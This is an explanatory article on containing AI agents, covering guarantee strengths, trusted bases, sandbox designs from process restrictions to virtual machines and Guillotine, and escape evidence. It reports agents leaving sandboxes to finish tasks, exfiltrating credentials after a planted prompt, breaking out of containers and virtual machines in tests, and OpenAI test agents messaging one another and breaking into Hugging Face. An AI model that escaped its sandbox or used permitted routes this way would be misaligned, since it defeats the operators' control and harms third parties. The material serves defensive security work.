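# AI containment methods: what each costs in capability and what it guarantees

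## What containment means, and how its guarantees and costs are measured

AI containment means putting barriers around an AI system so that it can do only limited harm, whatever it tries to do. A barrier may be software (such as a locked-down virtual computer or a filter on network traffic), a short list of permitted actions, or a person who has to approve a step before it happens. Some writers call this AI boxing or AI confinement. Much of the early literature was about imagined machines far smarter than people. The problem is now more ordinary, because companies let AI systems run commands, edit files and handle customer accounts, sometimes with little human oversight.

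Barriers that contain an AI system can also make it less useful. Without an internet connection, a system can't leak a customer list online or look up information it needs. So for any containment method, it is worth asking how much useful work it prevents and how sure anyone can be that it will work.

### Containment and alignment

Alignment is the attempt to shape what an AI system is inclined to do, mostly through training, so that it acts on the values its makers intended. Containment limits the system's effects without changing its inclinations. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, used the word for barriers that would stop an experimental AI, about as capable as a person, from faking its test results, hiding copies of itself or breaking into computers on the internet. As a lasting solution, they put more hope in a system that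 learns what people value and furthers it (value learning), and that helps its makers fix its faults, or at least does not resist them (corrigibility). Such a system would not need containment, but developers seldom get software right on the first try, and containment would let them test early versions safely. By contrast, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* says that a system that keeps improving itself would need both containment and alignment "in perpetuity".

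*Position* (2026) answers a version of the objection that containment matters only because alignment is unfinished. It discusses controllability, meaning whether a deployed system stays under explicit authority when its default behaviour turns out to be unsafe. A model can behave well in ordinary use and still fail to obey a stop signal, so better average behaviour does not ensure controllability. The same reasoning applies to barriers, and it is strongest while nobody can verify a model's inclinations.

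A rough way to tell containment from alignment is to ask whether a measure still works if the model ignores it. System prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, fail this test. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) points out that they sit inside the model's context window, the text the model is working from. Keeping customer records on a machine the agent cannot reach is therefore containment, but telling the agent never to open them is not.

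Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same distinction. Training and prompts shape what Claude models tend to do, while the environment determines what they can reach. If a password never enters the sandbox (a restricted environment for running untrusted software), nobody can steal it from there. Anthropic uses the word containment only for such limits on access and treats human supervision as the alternative. But if the agent cannot proceed without approval, that requirement is also a barrier, so supervision is one method of containment in the wider sense.

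### Agents, and one that repairs a billing program

Most practical containment work now concerns AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the term has no settled definition and uses the working definition "a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks" for a user. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, more concretely describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools. The model alone only produces output. The scaffolding turns some of that output into commands, and many containment barriers operate at that point or below it.

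Suppose a company's billing program has begun to charge some customers twice, and the company asks an agent to repair it. To work as a human programmer would, the agent needs four things, each of which makes some harm possible:

- The program's code, to read and change. The agent could plant a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker.
- A library (a package of ready-made code) from the internet. Its files could carry instructions meant for the agent, which then works for whoever wrote them.
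- Test data containing customer records. These could leak.
- Permission to publish the fix. A bad fix could put wrong charges on thousands of bills before anyone looked at it.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical case similar to this one. A company gives a customer-support agent broad access and adds another firm's scheduling component without checking it thoroughly. An attacker takes over the component, reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, and gains customer data and some control over payments.

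### Misuse, misbehaviour and attack

Anthropic sorts the possible harms by where they start. A user may misuse the agent out of malice or carelessness, as when a programmer in a hurry tells the billing agent to skip a safety check. The agent may misbehave by taking a harmful step nobody asked for, such as copying the customer records somewhere convenient. Or an outsider may attack the agent through its tools, its files or the network. NIST's list overlaps with this one, but it leaves out misuse and adds models with deliberately planted backdoors.

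Misbehaviour can persist as models improve. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic's models have left a sandbox to finish a task.

Prompt injection is the outside attack most particular to agents. The attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by passing the text to the database in a form that the database never treats as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they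 process everything as one stream of tokens, or fragments of text, and predict the next, with no built-in difference between the user's request and a sentence in a stranger's file. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away entirely, and that designers should concentrate on limiting what the system can do once somebody has fooled it. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use prompt injection against agents.

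People disagree about how much of the danger comes from prompt injection. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* calls it the most visible threat from agents "and the least of it", since models also do harmful things that no attacker suggested. The ranking matters less for containment, because a good barrier holds whatever the cause. The causes also overlap. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher posing as a colleague got an employee to start Claude with a malicious prompt, and in 24 of 25 runs Claude sent secret credentials outside the company. The attacker was effectively an outsider, the user was honest, and the model did what the user appeared to want. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have helped.

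### Three strengths of guarantee

A guarantee is a claim that, under stated assumptions, a stated kind of harm cannot happen or happens less often than a stated rate. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks guarantees by the set of adversarial situations each covers, and distinguishes three strengths: empirical, distributional and universal.

An empirical guarantee covers the cases that someone has tried. For example, testers might give the billing agent 500 booby-trapped libraries and find that it leaks no customer records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public effort of this kind, a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models of the time across 41 tasks. In most tasks, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign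 of it in its final reply. One such action was planting a backdoor while fixing a bug for a user. Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have. However, successful attacks kept arriving at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. The models tested have also aged, and results for last year's models and attacks do not transfer to this year's. Gray Swan, the company behind the contest, has therefore had to rerun it several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the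 same prompt injection*, reported that a large collection of attacks may contain the same attack many times over, so a system that has blocked thousands of attempts may have faced only a few different ones.

A distributional guarantee covers an assumed range of inputs and is usually stated as a rate. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of *n* failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1% and *n* is 3,000. So testers who see 3,000 attempts all fail can say, with about 95% confidence, that the true success rate is below 0.1%, provided that future attempts resemble the ones they sampled. An attacker has an incentive to make attempts that differ from those, and can also keep trying. Anthropic reports that on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt,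 and 5–6% of the time when they had 100 attempts and could adapt.

A universal guarantee covers every action the AI could take through a given interface, so it doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do. The proof assumes the model might return any permitted type of action at any moment, and shows that the software around it lets only harmless ones through. Moon and Varshney have proved such a guarantee for one small agent framework. For the billing agent, a universal guarantee might be that no request the agent can make through this interface will send data to an address that is not on the approved list.

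Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the set of situations *S* that each covers, with *S*(empirical) ⊆ *S*(distributional) ⊆ *S*(universal). This order is useful but only approximate, because a distributional guarantee allows some failures and so does not guarantee any single case that a tester tried. They class alignment training as distributional when its assumptions hold, and red teaming (hired or volunteer attackers looking for weaknesses) as empirical. In their view, no method that acts on the model itself can give more than a distributional guarantee, because each depends on learned behaviour that nobody can fully check. Ordinary sandboxes act outside the model but still give only an empirical guarantee, because people audit them and do not prove them correct.

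The ladder ranks guarantees by the range of situations they cover, not by the seriousness of the harm they prevent. Moon and Varshney's universal guarantee covers only harms that show up as actions at the boundary. It could stop customer records from leaving, but it could not establish that the agent's account of its repair is honest or that the repaired program now charges people correctly.

### The trusted base

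Every guarantee also depends on a trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The guarantee still holds if anything outside the base fails or turns hostile, but a fault inside the base can void it without any sign in the original test results or proof.

Even a plain test result has a trusted base. The company has to trust that the test log recorded what the agent did, and that the system it runs today is the one it tested. A distributional claim also requires trust in the sampling. A universal claim removes the AI model from the base, which is its main attraction. In Moon and Varshney's case, the base still includes the written policy, the program that checks the proof, the compiler, and the condition that every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the verified layer. If the billing agent has another route to the network, records can leave through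 it even though the proof is valid.

Faults in a trusted base can stay hidden for years. In April 2026, UCLA's notice *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability Copy Fail* (2026) warned of a flaw that a 2017 change had introduced into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on which many sandboxes depend. The flaw let software escape from a container, a common type of sandbox, to the machine underneath, and attackers were already using it. For about nine years, every guarantee that relied on that part of the kernel was weaker than it looked.

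Proof can shrink the trusted computing base. The seL4 kernel has machine-checked proofs from its specification down to its binary code, so the "empirical" rating for sandboxes describes those in common use, not every possible sandbox. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs still rely on assumptions about boot code, handwritten assembly code and the hardware, among other things, and faults may remain in some of the low-level parts that people have reviewed by hand. That leaves much less to trust than a whole operating system.

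### What containment takes away

Capability cost is the capability an agent loses through containment, and its simplest form is a task the agent can no longer do. When Claude runs code inside Anthropic's chat product, it works in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Little can go wrong there, but the agent has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files. David C relays a stricter rule from an online discussion: when a model processes material from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Once the billing agent had opened a stranger's library, it would have only a stranger's privileges and so could not publish to the billing system. The Record reported that the person who proposed the rule accepted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents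 only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. A company that took this advice would leave the billing repair to its programmers.

Even when containment leaves a task possible, the agent may finish it less often. The natural way to measure this is to compare the share of a fixed set of tasks that the agent completes with and without the barrier. Wrongly blocked steps are one cause of the difference. For example, the automatic approval system in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If the blocks are independent, a job of 200 harmless commands has about a 55% chance of at least one block.

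Containment also adds computing overhead. Starting a full virtual machine takes more computing power than starting a light sandbox, and emulating a processor instruction by instruction takes far more than either. Scanning each file before the agent reads it adds delay even when computing power is plentiful, as does waiting for a person to answer. Finally, containment takes up people's time. Someone has to read the approval requests, keep the allowlist (the only destinations or tools an agent may use) up to date, and investigate the alarms.

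A developer can often reduce one of these costs by accepting more of another. Claude Code at first asked for permission before each risky step. After Anthropic put it in a sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84%. A comparison that counted only computing overhead would show the sandbox purely as a loss, because it would leave out the drop in prompts.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues classify containment by how much developers will tolerate. Light containment, such as hardware virtualisation, network firewalls and software sandboxes, is simple and convenient enough for a team to adopt even if it expects no breakthrough. Medium containment adds costs that a responsible team would accept once it thought it might be dealing with human-level AI, as long as they stayed within the same order of magnitude. It includes preventing the AI from accumulating information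 about its researchers between runs, real-time outside supervision with regular drills, instruction-level virtualisation and specialised hardware.

Heavy containment has to withstand a superintelligent system, and there must be strong theoretical reasons to believe that it will. One method allows the AI only a few yes/no answers, securely shuffled before anybody sees them, so that it has no room to manipulate its readers. Another runs the AI under homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. A third puts the data centre somewhere very hard to reach. Babcock and colleagues expected such measures to be out of the question in a competitive race, because any team that used them would fall behind.

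The scheme defines light and medium containment by the burden they impose, but heavy containment by how much confidence it deserves, so a method that was both fully secure and easy to use would not clearly fit any category. A method can also change category. For example, a reliable mechanism that uses little computing power but does not work with researchers' usual tools counts as medium until somebody fixes the incompatibility.

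The billing agent could not do its job under heavy containment, because it could not rewrite a program through a handful of yes/no answers. Companies mostly use light containment. Anthropic's products rely on virtual machines, process sandboxes and network filters, all of which count as light in the 2017 scheme. Babcock and colleagues thought light containment was unlikely to hold a superintelligent system.

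## Sandboxing: isolating the software that runs the agent

An agent that repairs a program has to run commands, for example to edit files, install a library or start the tests. A sandbox confines those commands to one part of a larger machine, called the host. The AI model that requests them usually runs elsewhere, in its developer's data centre, and exchanges text with the agent software over the network. An ordinary sandbox therefore does not confine the model itself.

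How well a sandbox isolates an agent depends mostly on what the agent's code shares with the host. To open a file or send data, a program has to make a request to a kernel, known as a system call. If those calls go straight to the host's kernel, one flaw like Copy Fail may be enough to let the agent out. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) therefore classifies sandboxes by whether the boundary lies at the shared kernel, inside a programming language's runtime, or around a virtual machine with its own kernel.

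### Process restrictions and containers

The lightest method is to run the agent's code as an ordinary program and have the host's kernel refuse some of its requests, such as reading outside one folder or connecting to an unlisted address. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes such a sandbox, built from existing Linux features. It needs no administrator rights and adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. A Redis database ran inside it with no measurable slowdown, and common build tools worked once they had access to their temporary folders. Rules about particular internet hosts add more delay because a supervising program has to check each message. A short network exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which hardly matters when a call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

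The weakness is that isolation depends on the entire host kernel, as well as the supervising program, working correctly. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats Sandlock is meant to stop. They recommend a small virtual machine instead for running hostile code from several customers on one server.

A container gives the agent its own view of the files, processes and network, along with a packaged copy of the software it needs. The agent can install packages without changing the host's, but the host's kernel still handles its system calls. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products on one server and found that the container product ran on the host's kernel. The agent could therefore exploit any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger, until somebody patched the host.

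Containers need little memory. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak, so 512 of them used 5% of a large server's memory. Starting a container takes longer than applying process restrictions. On Wang and Zheng's workstation, Docker, a widely used container system, took 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command. Redis running in Docker reached about 76% of its normal throughput.

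*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon service that created 3.1 million containers in two weeks to train coding agents. The code runs with administrator rights inside each container and shares a kernel with other workloads, and Yan and colleagues do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour. They had practical reasons for not using stronger isolation. Giving each sandbox a small virtual machine would require either dedicated physical servers or virtual machines nested inside others, and gVisor, the main alternative, only partly supports the filter they use to block outgoing traffic.

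Blocking that traffic can also distort test results. Yan and colleagues ran the tests for 500 software fixes known to be good, and 11 got a different verdict when the sandbox had no outbound network access. A correct repair to the billing program could fail its tests for the same reason.

### User-space kernels

gVisor puts a program between the agent and the host that does a kernel's job. It answers most of the agent's system calls itself and passes relatively few requests to the real kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that gVisor's filter lets it make 84 kinds of system call to the host, whereas the container product had no such filter at all. They also checked 14 kernel features that past attacks had exploited to take over a machine or leave a container. Code in gVisor could reach 5 of them, and code in the ordinary container could reach 11. Reaching a feature is not the same as exploiting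 it, but fewer reachable features leave less to get right. The trusted base is now gVisor itself plus the parts of the host kernel that it still uses.

Some build tools may run slowly or fail in gVisor because they depend on unusual details of system calls. Otherwise, gVisor slows an agent only slightly. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reported that, in a healthcare deployment, it added 2–5 milliseconds to each new connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20–40%. The model itself took between half a second and three seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the added delay.

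### Small and full virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on hardware simulated by a program called a monitor. An agent that takes complete control of that kernel still has to break through the monitor to reach the host. Firecracker is a monitor that stays small by simulating only a few devices. It doesn't simulate a graphics processor, so an agent that needs to train or run its own model has to work elsewhere. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 55 system calls that Firecracker is permitted to make to the host, the fewest they could establish for any of the five products.

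*Nanvix* (2026), which proposes a faster kind of virtual machine, timed the existing options on a single server. The test program did little more than return a short message, so most of the measured time comes from isolation.

| Isolation | Median time to first reply from a new sandbox | Median round trip once running | Peak requests per second, each in a new sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3 ms | 121 µs | 4,310 |
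| gVisor | 161 ms | 387 µs | 9 |
| Firecracker, fresh start | 1,055 ms | 240 µs | 43 |
| Firecracker, from a saved snapshot | 69 ms | not given | 43 |

*Tracekit Box* (2026) reports a much lower boot time for Firecracker, in the low hundreds of milliseconds, probably because the *Nanvix* measurement also includes setting up the network and starting the application. Snapshots save memory as well as time. At the peak rate, Firecracker used about 2.2 GB when it started every machine from scratch and about 0.4 GB when it restored them from snapshots.

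Stronger isolation is not always slower. gVisor starts faster than a fresh Firecracker machine but takes longer to answer once both are running. *ParaCell* (2026) found that a trivial system call took 404 nanoseconds in a plain container and only 96 in a container inside a virtual machine. The host kernel's defences against leaks through the processor slowed the plain container, while the virtual machine handled the call in its own kernel. On some memory-heavy programs, however, the virtual machine was up to 50% slower. Compared with ParaCell's own design, the virtual machine took about 1.5 times as long to bring in a new page of memory on a physical server, and about 14 times as long when nested inside another virtual machine. Many companies rent virtual machines rather than physical servers, so nesting may be the only way for them to use this kind of sandbox.

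A full virtual machine imitates a complete computer, sometimes with a desktop, so an agent can use the same programs as an office worker. It also emulates more hardware, which adds to the code that must be trusted. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Apple's macOS, needs a 52 GB disk image. Copying the image for each machine took about five minutes. Sharing one base image and storing only each machine's changes cut start-up to under 30 seconds, but a host with 64 GB of memory could run only seven machines at once.

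The order of strength is only approximate, because products of the same kind differ a lot. The two small-virtual-machine products that did not use Firecracker left 11 and 12 of the 14 risky features accessible, no better than the container. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the five overall.

### Physical disconnection

A machine with no network link shares no kernel, virtual machine monitor or cable with the outside world. Its trusted base consists mostly of the people who carry files in and out, the drives they use, and whoever must make sure no wireless link is left on.

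Disconnecting the machine from the network severely limits what the agent can do. The model has to run on that machine, which rules out models offered only over the internet and requires enough local computing power. Somebody also has to fetch each library by hand, and a coding agent often needs another one halfway through a job. An operator can also disconnect a misbehaving system in an emergency, which stops further harm through that connection but cannot recover data that has already been sent.

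### What the billing agent can still do

Under process restrictions, the billing agent can read and change the program's code, run the tests and fetch the library if its source is on the allowlist, but it cannot install software that needs administrator rights. A container allows such installations, although somebody has to copy the repaired code out before the container is deleted. gVisor allows the same work as a container unless a tool depends on a system call that gVisor handles badly. A small virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, and a full virtual machine could also reproduce the office computer on which staff view the bills. On a disconnected machine, the agent can edit and test the code, but a person has to bring it the library and publish the fix.

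In all six cases, the agent can plant a backdoor in the billing program. Disconnecting the sandbox doesn't prevent this, because whoever copies the fix out of the sandbox also copies the backdoor. If the sandbox contains customer records and has an open route to the internet, the records can leave by that route, however strong the isolation is otherwise. Sandboxing protects what is outside the sandbox, but it does little to protect what the company puts inside or to make what it later takes out safe to use.

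### Anthropic's three product designs

Anthropic uses three of these kinds of isolation and chose among them based largely on what each product has to do and how much its users understand.

The chat product, claude.ai, uses a temporary container isolated with gVisor. The user's computer is not at risk, so the design mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another. To use it for the billing repair, a programmer would have to upload the relevant files and copy the result back.

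Claude Code works on the programmer's own computer, because a coding agent is of limited use without access to the files and tools there. Its sandbox uses process restrictions built into macOS and Linux. The agent can read files, can write only inside the project folder, and has no network access by default. It can still damage the project. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to restrict each command, so a persuasive hidden instruction or a careless click can lead it to run a command without restrictions. The design relies on users being able to understand the commands they approve.

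Users also have to turn the sandbox on, and it guarantees nothing to those who leave it off. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, listed Claude Code's sandbox as optional in July 2026 and found no operating-system sandbox in OpenCode, Aider or OpenClaw. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his professional and university networks, so the figure is only a rough indication.

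Claude Cowork is for office workers, who may be unable to judge whether a technical command is safe. Anthropic therefore runs it in a full virtual machine that can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, and the user can make the selected folder read-only or allow changes but not deletions. Two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside its kernel, so they should keep working even if the agent gains full control inside it.

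The selected folder remains exposed. In one reported attack, instructions hidden in a file got Claude to upload other files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The attack worked without breaking out of the virtual machine, because the machine had to be able to reach that service. Isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity inside the machine. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring.

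Cowork's control loop, the part of the scaffolding that passes text to the model and carries out the commands in its replies, originally ran inside the virtual machine too. This meant that no component outside the virtual machine could make an exception for a command. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and kept code execution inside the virtual machine.

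Anthropic judges that moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine reduced security only a little, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network connections of any code that Claude runs. That seems right for the code, but the loop is now part of the trusted base, since any flaw in it would be in a program running directly on the user's computer. Anthropic also moved out the local connectors that link Claude to other software. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, tended to break when it was updated, and sometimes needed access to a database on the host. A malicious connector would now run outside the virtual machine, like any other program the user installed.

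### Designs for hostile models

Some researchers assume that the agent will get out of its sandbox. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) assume that it has taken over the kernel of its virtual machine and may also be working with a compromised host. In many agent systems, this would also compromise the supervisor, the software that checks the agent's requests and keeps the log. Airlock puts the supervisor in a second virtual machine and relies on the processor to isolate each machine's private memory from the other machine and from the host. The agent's files and network traffic pass through the supervisor's machine, which also holds the passwords.

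Abdollahi and colleagues timed Airlock on 12 agent tasks. Work on the local machine took 33% longer, but the whole task took only 7% longer (91.4 seconds instead of 85.7) because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Throughput for large data transfers fell by 51–70%. Keeping a tamper-proof record of the agent's actions added 4% to the total time. They ran these tests on a development board that imitates the necessary processor features, and they did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

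Airlock removes the host's operating system from its trusted base, but the processor, its firmware and all the software in the supervisor's machine remain. If the agent breaks into that machine, the controls fail, although the earlier log entries survive. Airlock also can't detect dishonesty in a permitted action, such as publishing the billing fix.

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) goes further and proposes a way to confine the model itself. It describes a hypervisor, the layer that runs and controls virtual machines, designed for models that could threaten humanity. Mickens and colleagues worry especially that such a model would study its sandbox for a way out. On a normal processor it might succeed, because the hypervisor and the software it controls take turns on the same circuits, and each can sometimes read traces the other leaves there.

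Guillotine would physically separate the model from the hypervisor. The model would run on its own processor cores with its own memory, and no wire would connect those cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores could pause the model, read its memory or cut its power. To try to keep the model from improving itself, they could also stop it from adding new executable code. Everything the model sent or received, including its requests to graphics processors, would go through channels that the hypervisor monitors.

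Mickens and colleagues define six levels of isolation:

1. Standard: the model works normally through the monitored channels.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs.
3. Severed: the model loses every channel but stays switched on for examination.
4. Offline: the machine loses power, and switches physically disconnect its cables.
5. Decapitation: the cables are damaged, so somebody has to replace them before the model can run again.
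6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machine and its surroundings.

Seven administrators would control the level. Any three could tighten it, but relaxing it would take five, so a model that had persuaded four of them would still lack the votes to relax it. The hypervisor's software could tighten the level on its own but never relax it. The control console and the hypervisor would also exchange regular signals, and the system would go offline if either stopped receiving them.

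The trusted base is still large. It includes special processors, the hypervisor (which Mickens and colleagues want to see proved correct), the physical switches and a detector of misbehaviour. The detector looks like the weakest part. Guillotine can give it plenty of evidence and act on its output, but the design doesn't specify how to recognise a dangerous model, and a model that the detector misses stays at the standard isolation level. Destroying one data centre would also not stop a copy that had already reached another.

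Nobody has measured how much Guillotine would add to the cost of running a model, because the paper describes a design and not a working system. Mickens and colleagues accept that it would raise this cost, and they want the law to require it for the most dangerous models. Graphics processors do most of a model's computation, so inspecting every request to them could add substantial overhead.

### Why the guarantee is usually empirical

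Except in rare cases such as seL4, confidence in a sandbox comes from years of use, attacks and fixes. Nobody has proved that code cannot escape a sandbox built on the Linux kernel, gVisor or Firecracker. The argument that a virtual machine is safer than a container is good, but it rests on their designs. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. Companies do not yet have a common set of escape rates to help them pick the best sandbox.

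A lack of published vulnerabilities can also mean that nobody has looked for them. One of the virtual-machine engines that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined had no published vulnerabilities, but it also had no academic study behind it and no regular fuzzing (feeding software malformed input to find faults). They treat its safety as unmeasured. The age of the software matters too. The self-hosted version of another product came by default with a version of Firecracker that nobody had updated for 399 days.

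Even a sound engine protects nothing if it is set up wrongly. During a check of Amazon's system, all six sandboxes labelled as cut off from the internet could reach it, because only a modified version of the software installed the block. The service now rejects the label unless it has installed the rules. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and three similar agent systems and found that several protections failed even against attackers of modest ability. Running the systems safely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. Similarly, at Anthropic the hypervisors and gVisor held up, and the part that failed was a network filter the company had written itself. A test of the billing agent's sandbox therefore has to cover the whole installation as the company using the agent will run it.

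## Escape: how often sandboxes have failed, and why

People use the word escape for several different failures of containment. In each one, the agent has an effect outside the boundary that the barriers should have prevented, but the causes differ and so do the repairs. The billing agent could escape in four ways:

- Breaking the barrier. The agent exploits a flaw in the sandbox software or the kernel and takes control of the host.
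- Using a barrier that somebody set up wrongly. The company believes the sandbox has no internet connection, but it does, and the agent uses it.
- Misusing a permitted route. The agent may contact the site that supplies its library, and it uploads customer records there.
- Influencing other agents through a shared service. Agents in separate sandboxes install software from the same server, and one of them leaves a message there that changes what another does.

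Only a broken barrier is a failure of the isolation technology itself. Nobody has a general rate for any type of sandbox failure. Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity tests, in which testers switch off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from hacking and ask it to hack something, so escapes are probably more common in these tests than in ordinary work.

### Breaking out of flawed containers

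*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can break out of containers. Its team, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, built a set of 18 tasks called SandboxEscapeBench. For each task, they planted a known weakness in a container or in the software around it. Some weaknesses are careless settings, such as far too many privileges, and others are published flaws in the container software or the kernel.

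The agent could run any command inside the container. It was told to escape, but not which weakness the container had. It succeeded if it read a secret text stored on the host machine. The host was itself a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped the container was still behind a second barrier.

In the first round, each model had five attempts at each task and could use 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. The large models did well on the easier tasks, which a security professional could solve in under half an hour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time on tasks of middle difficulty, and no model solved any task at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost only about a dollar. Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so an agent that fails on a small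 budget may succeed on a larger one.

Marchand and colleagues soon added results for newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It attempted each of the 18 tasks five times and solved every task at least once, with an overall success rate of about 84%. In all 14 failed runs, the agent had crashed the sandbox. These results are not directly comparable with those for the earlier models, because the newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the earlier ones.

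The tested systems always had a known way out, and nobody was watching for the attempt, so these figures do not show how likely an agent is to escape from a well-maintained system. A company that patches promptly and checks its settings would have removed most or all of the 18 weaknesses. Marchand and colleagues left out undiscovered flaws because they wanted a fixed test.

Even careful designers leave weaknesses behind. During development, models found four unintended ways to reach the secret text, two of them through default login details in the outer virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues advise developers not to rely on an ordinary Docker container alone, and cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the bare minimum.

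### Breaking out of a virtual machine

An ordinary virtual machine may not be enough either. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes a test the security company ran in August 2026. Its tester asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of the kind of virtual machine the tester normally used as a sandbox and read a file on the host.

The author counts three escapes, although the first was incomplete. In the first, the agent tried after about an hour to exploit a recently published flaw in the host's kernel and crashed the host. The author has no doubt that the attack would have worked after some revision. The tester then installed every kernel update available for Debian 12, an older version of Linux. The agent got out through flaws that the software's developers had already fixed, but the fixes had not reached Debian 12. Finally, the tester rebuilt the virtual machine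 software from its latest source code. The agent worked for about 12 hours with little guidance and got out by combining four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

Faster updates would have stopped the earlier attacks. They would have helped less against the last one, because a fix existed for only one of the four flaws, although that fix alone might have stopped the attack.

This was one tester on one machine, and the set-up favoured the agent in some ways. The host's defences against leaks through the processor were turned off, although the agent tried to exploit this and could not do so reliably. The agent software also started on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there, which could have made cheating easier. The author accepted that risk because the agent was likely to crash the virtual machine and a person could check any successful attack afterwards.

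The agent also tried to escape Firecracker, the small virtual machine monitor, and failed, but it crashed the host through kernel flaws that already had fixes. Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have escaped with more time, but considers Firecracker a much harder target. One failed attempt is weak evidence, though it is consistent with the argument that a monitor with fewer features gives an attacker less to exploit.

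A crash can do harm even when no data gets out. If the billing agent's sandbox shared a server with the live billing program, crashing the server would stop the company from billing anyone.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, in containers with no direct internet connection. OpenAI let them install software through a package server that fetched packages from outside. Many companies would consider this a sensible compromise, and it would suit the billing agent well.

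The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package server and used it to reach the internet. There had been warnings since May, when agents in training began leaving one another messages on the server. By 26 May some had reached the internet through it. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but let the run continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought the server down, and the next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took that server offline, tightened the rules and resumed testing on 7 July.

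An agent found another way through within two days. Two agents also gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

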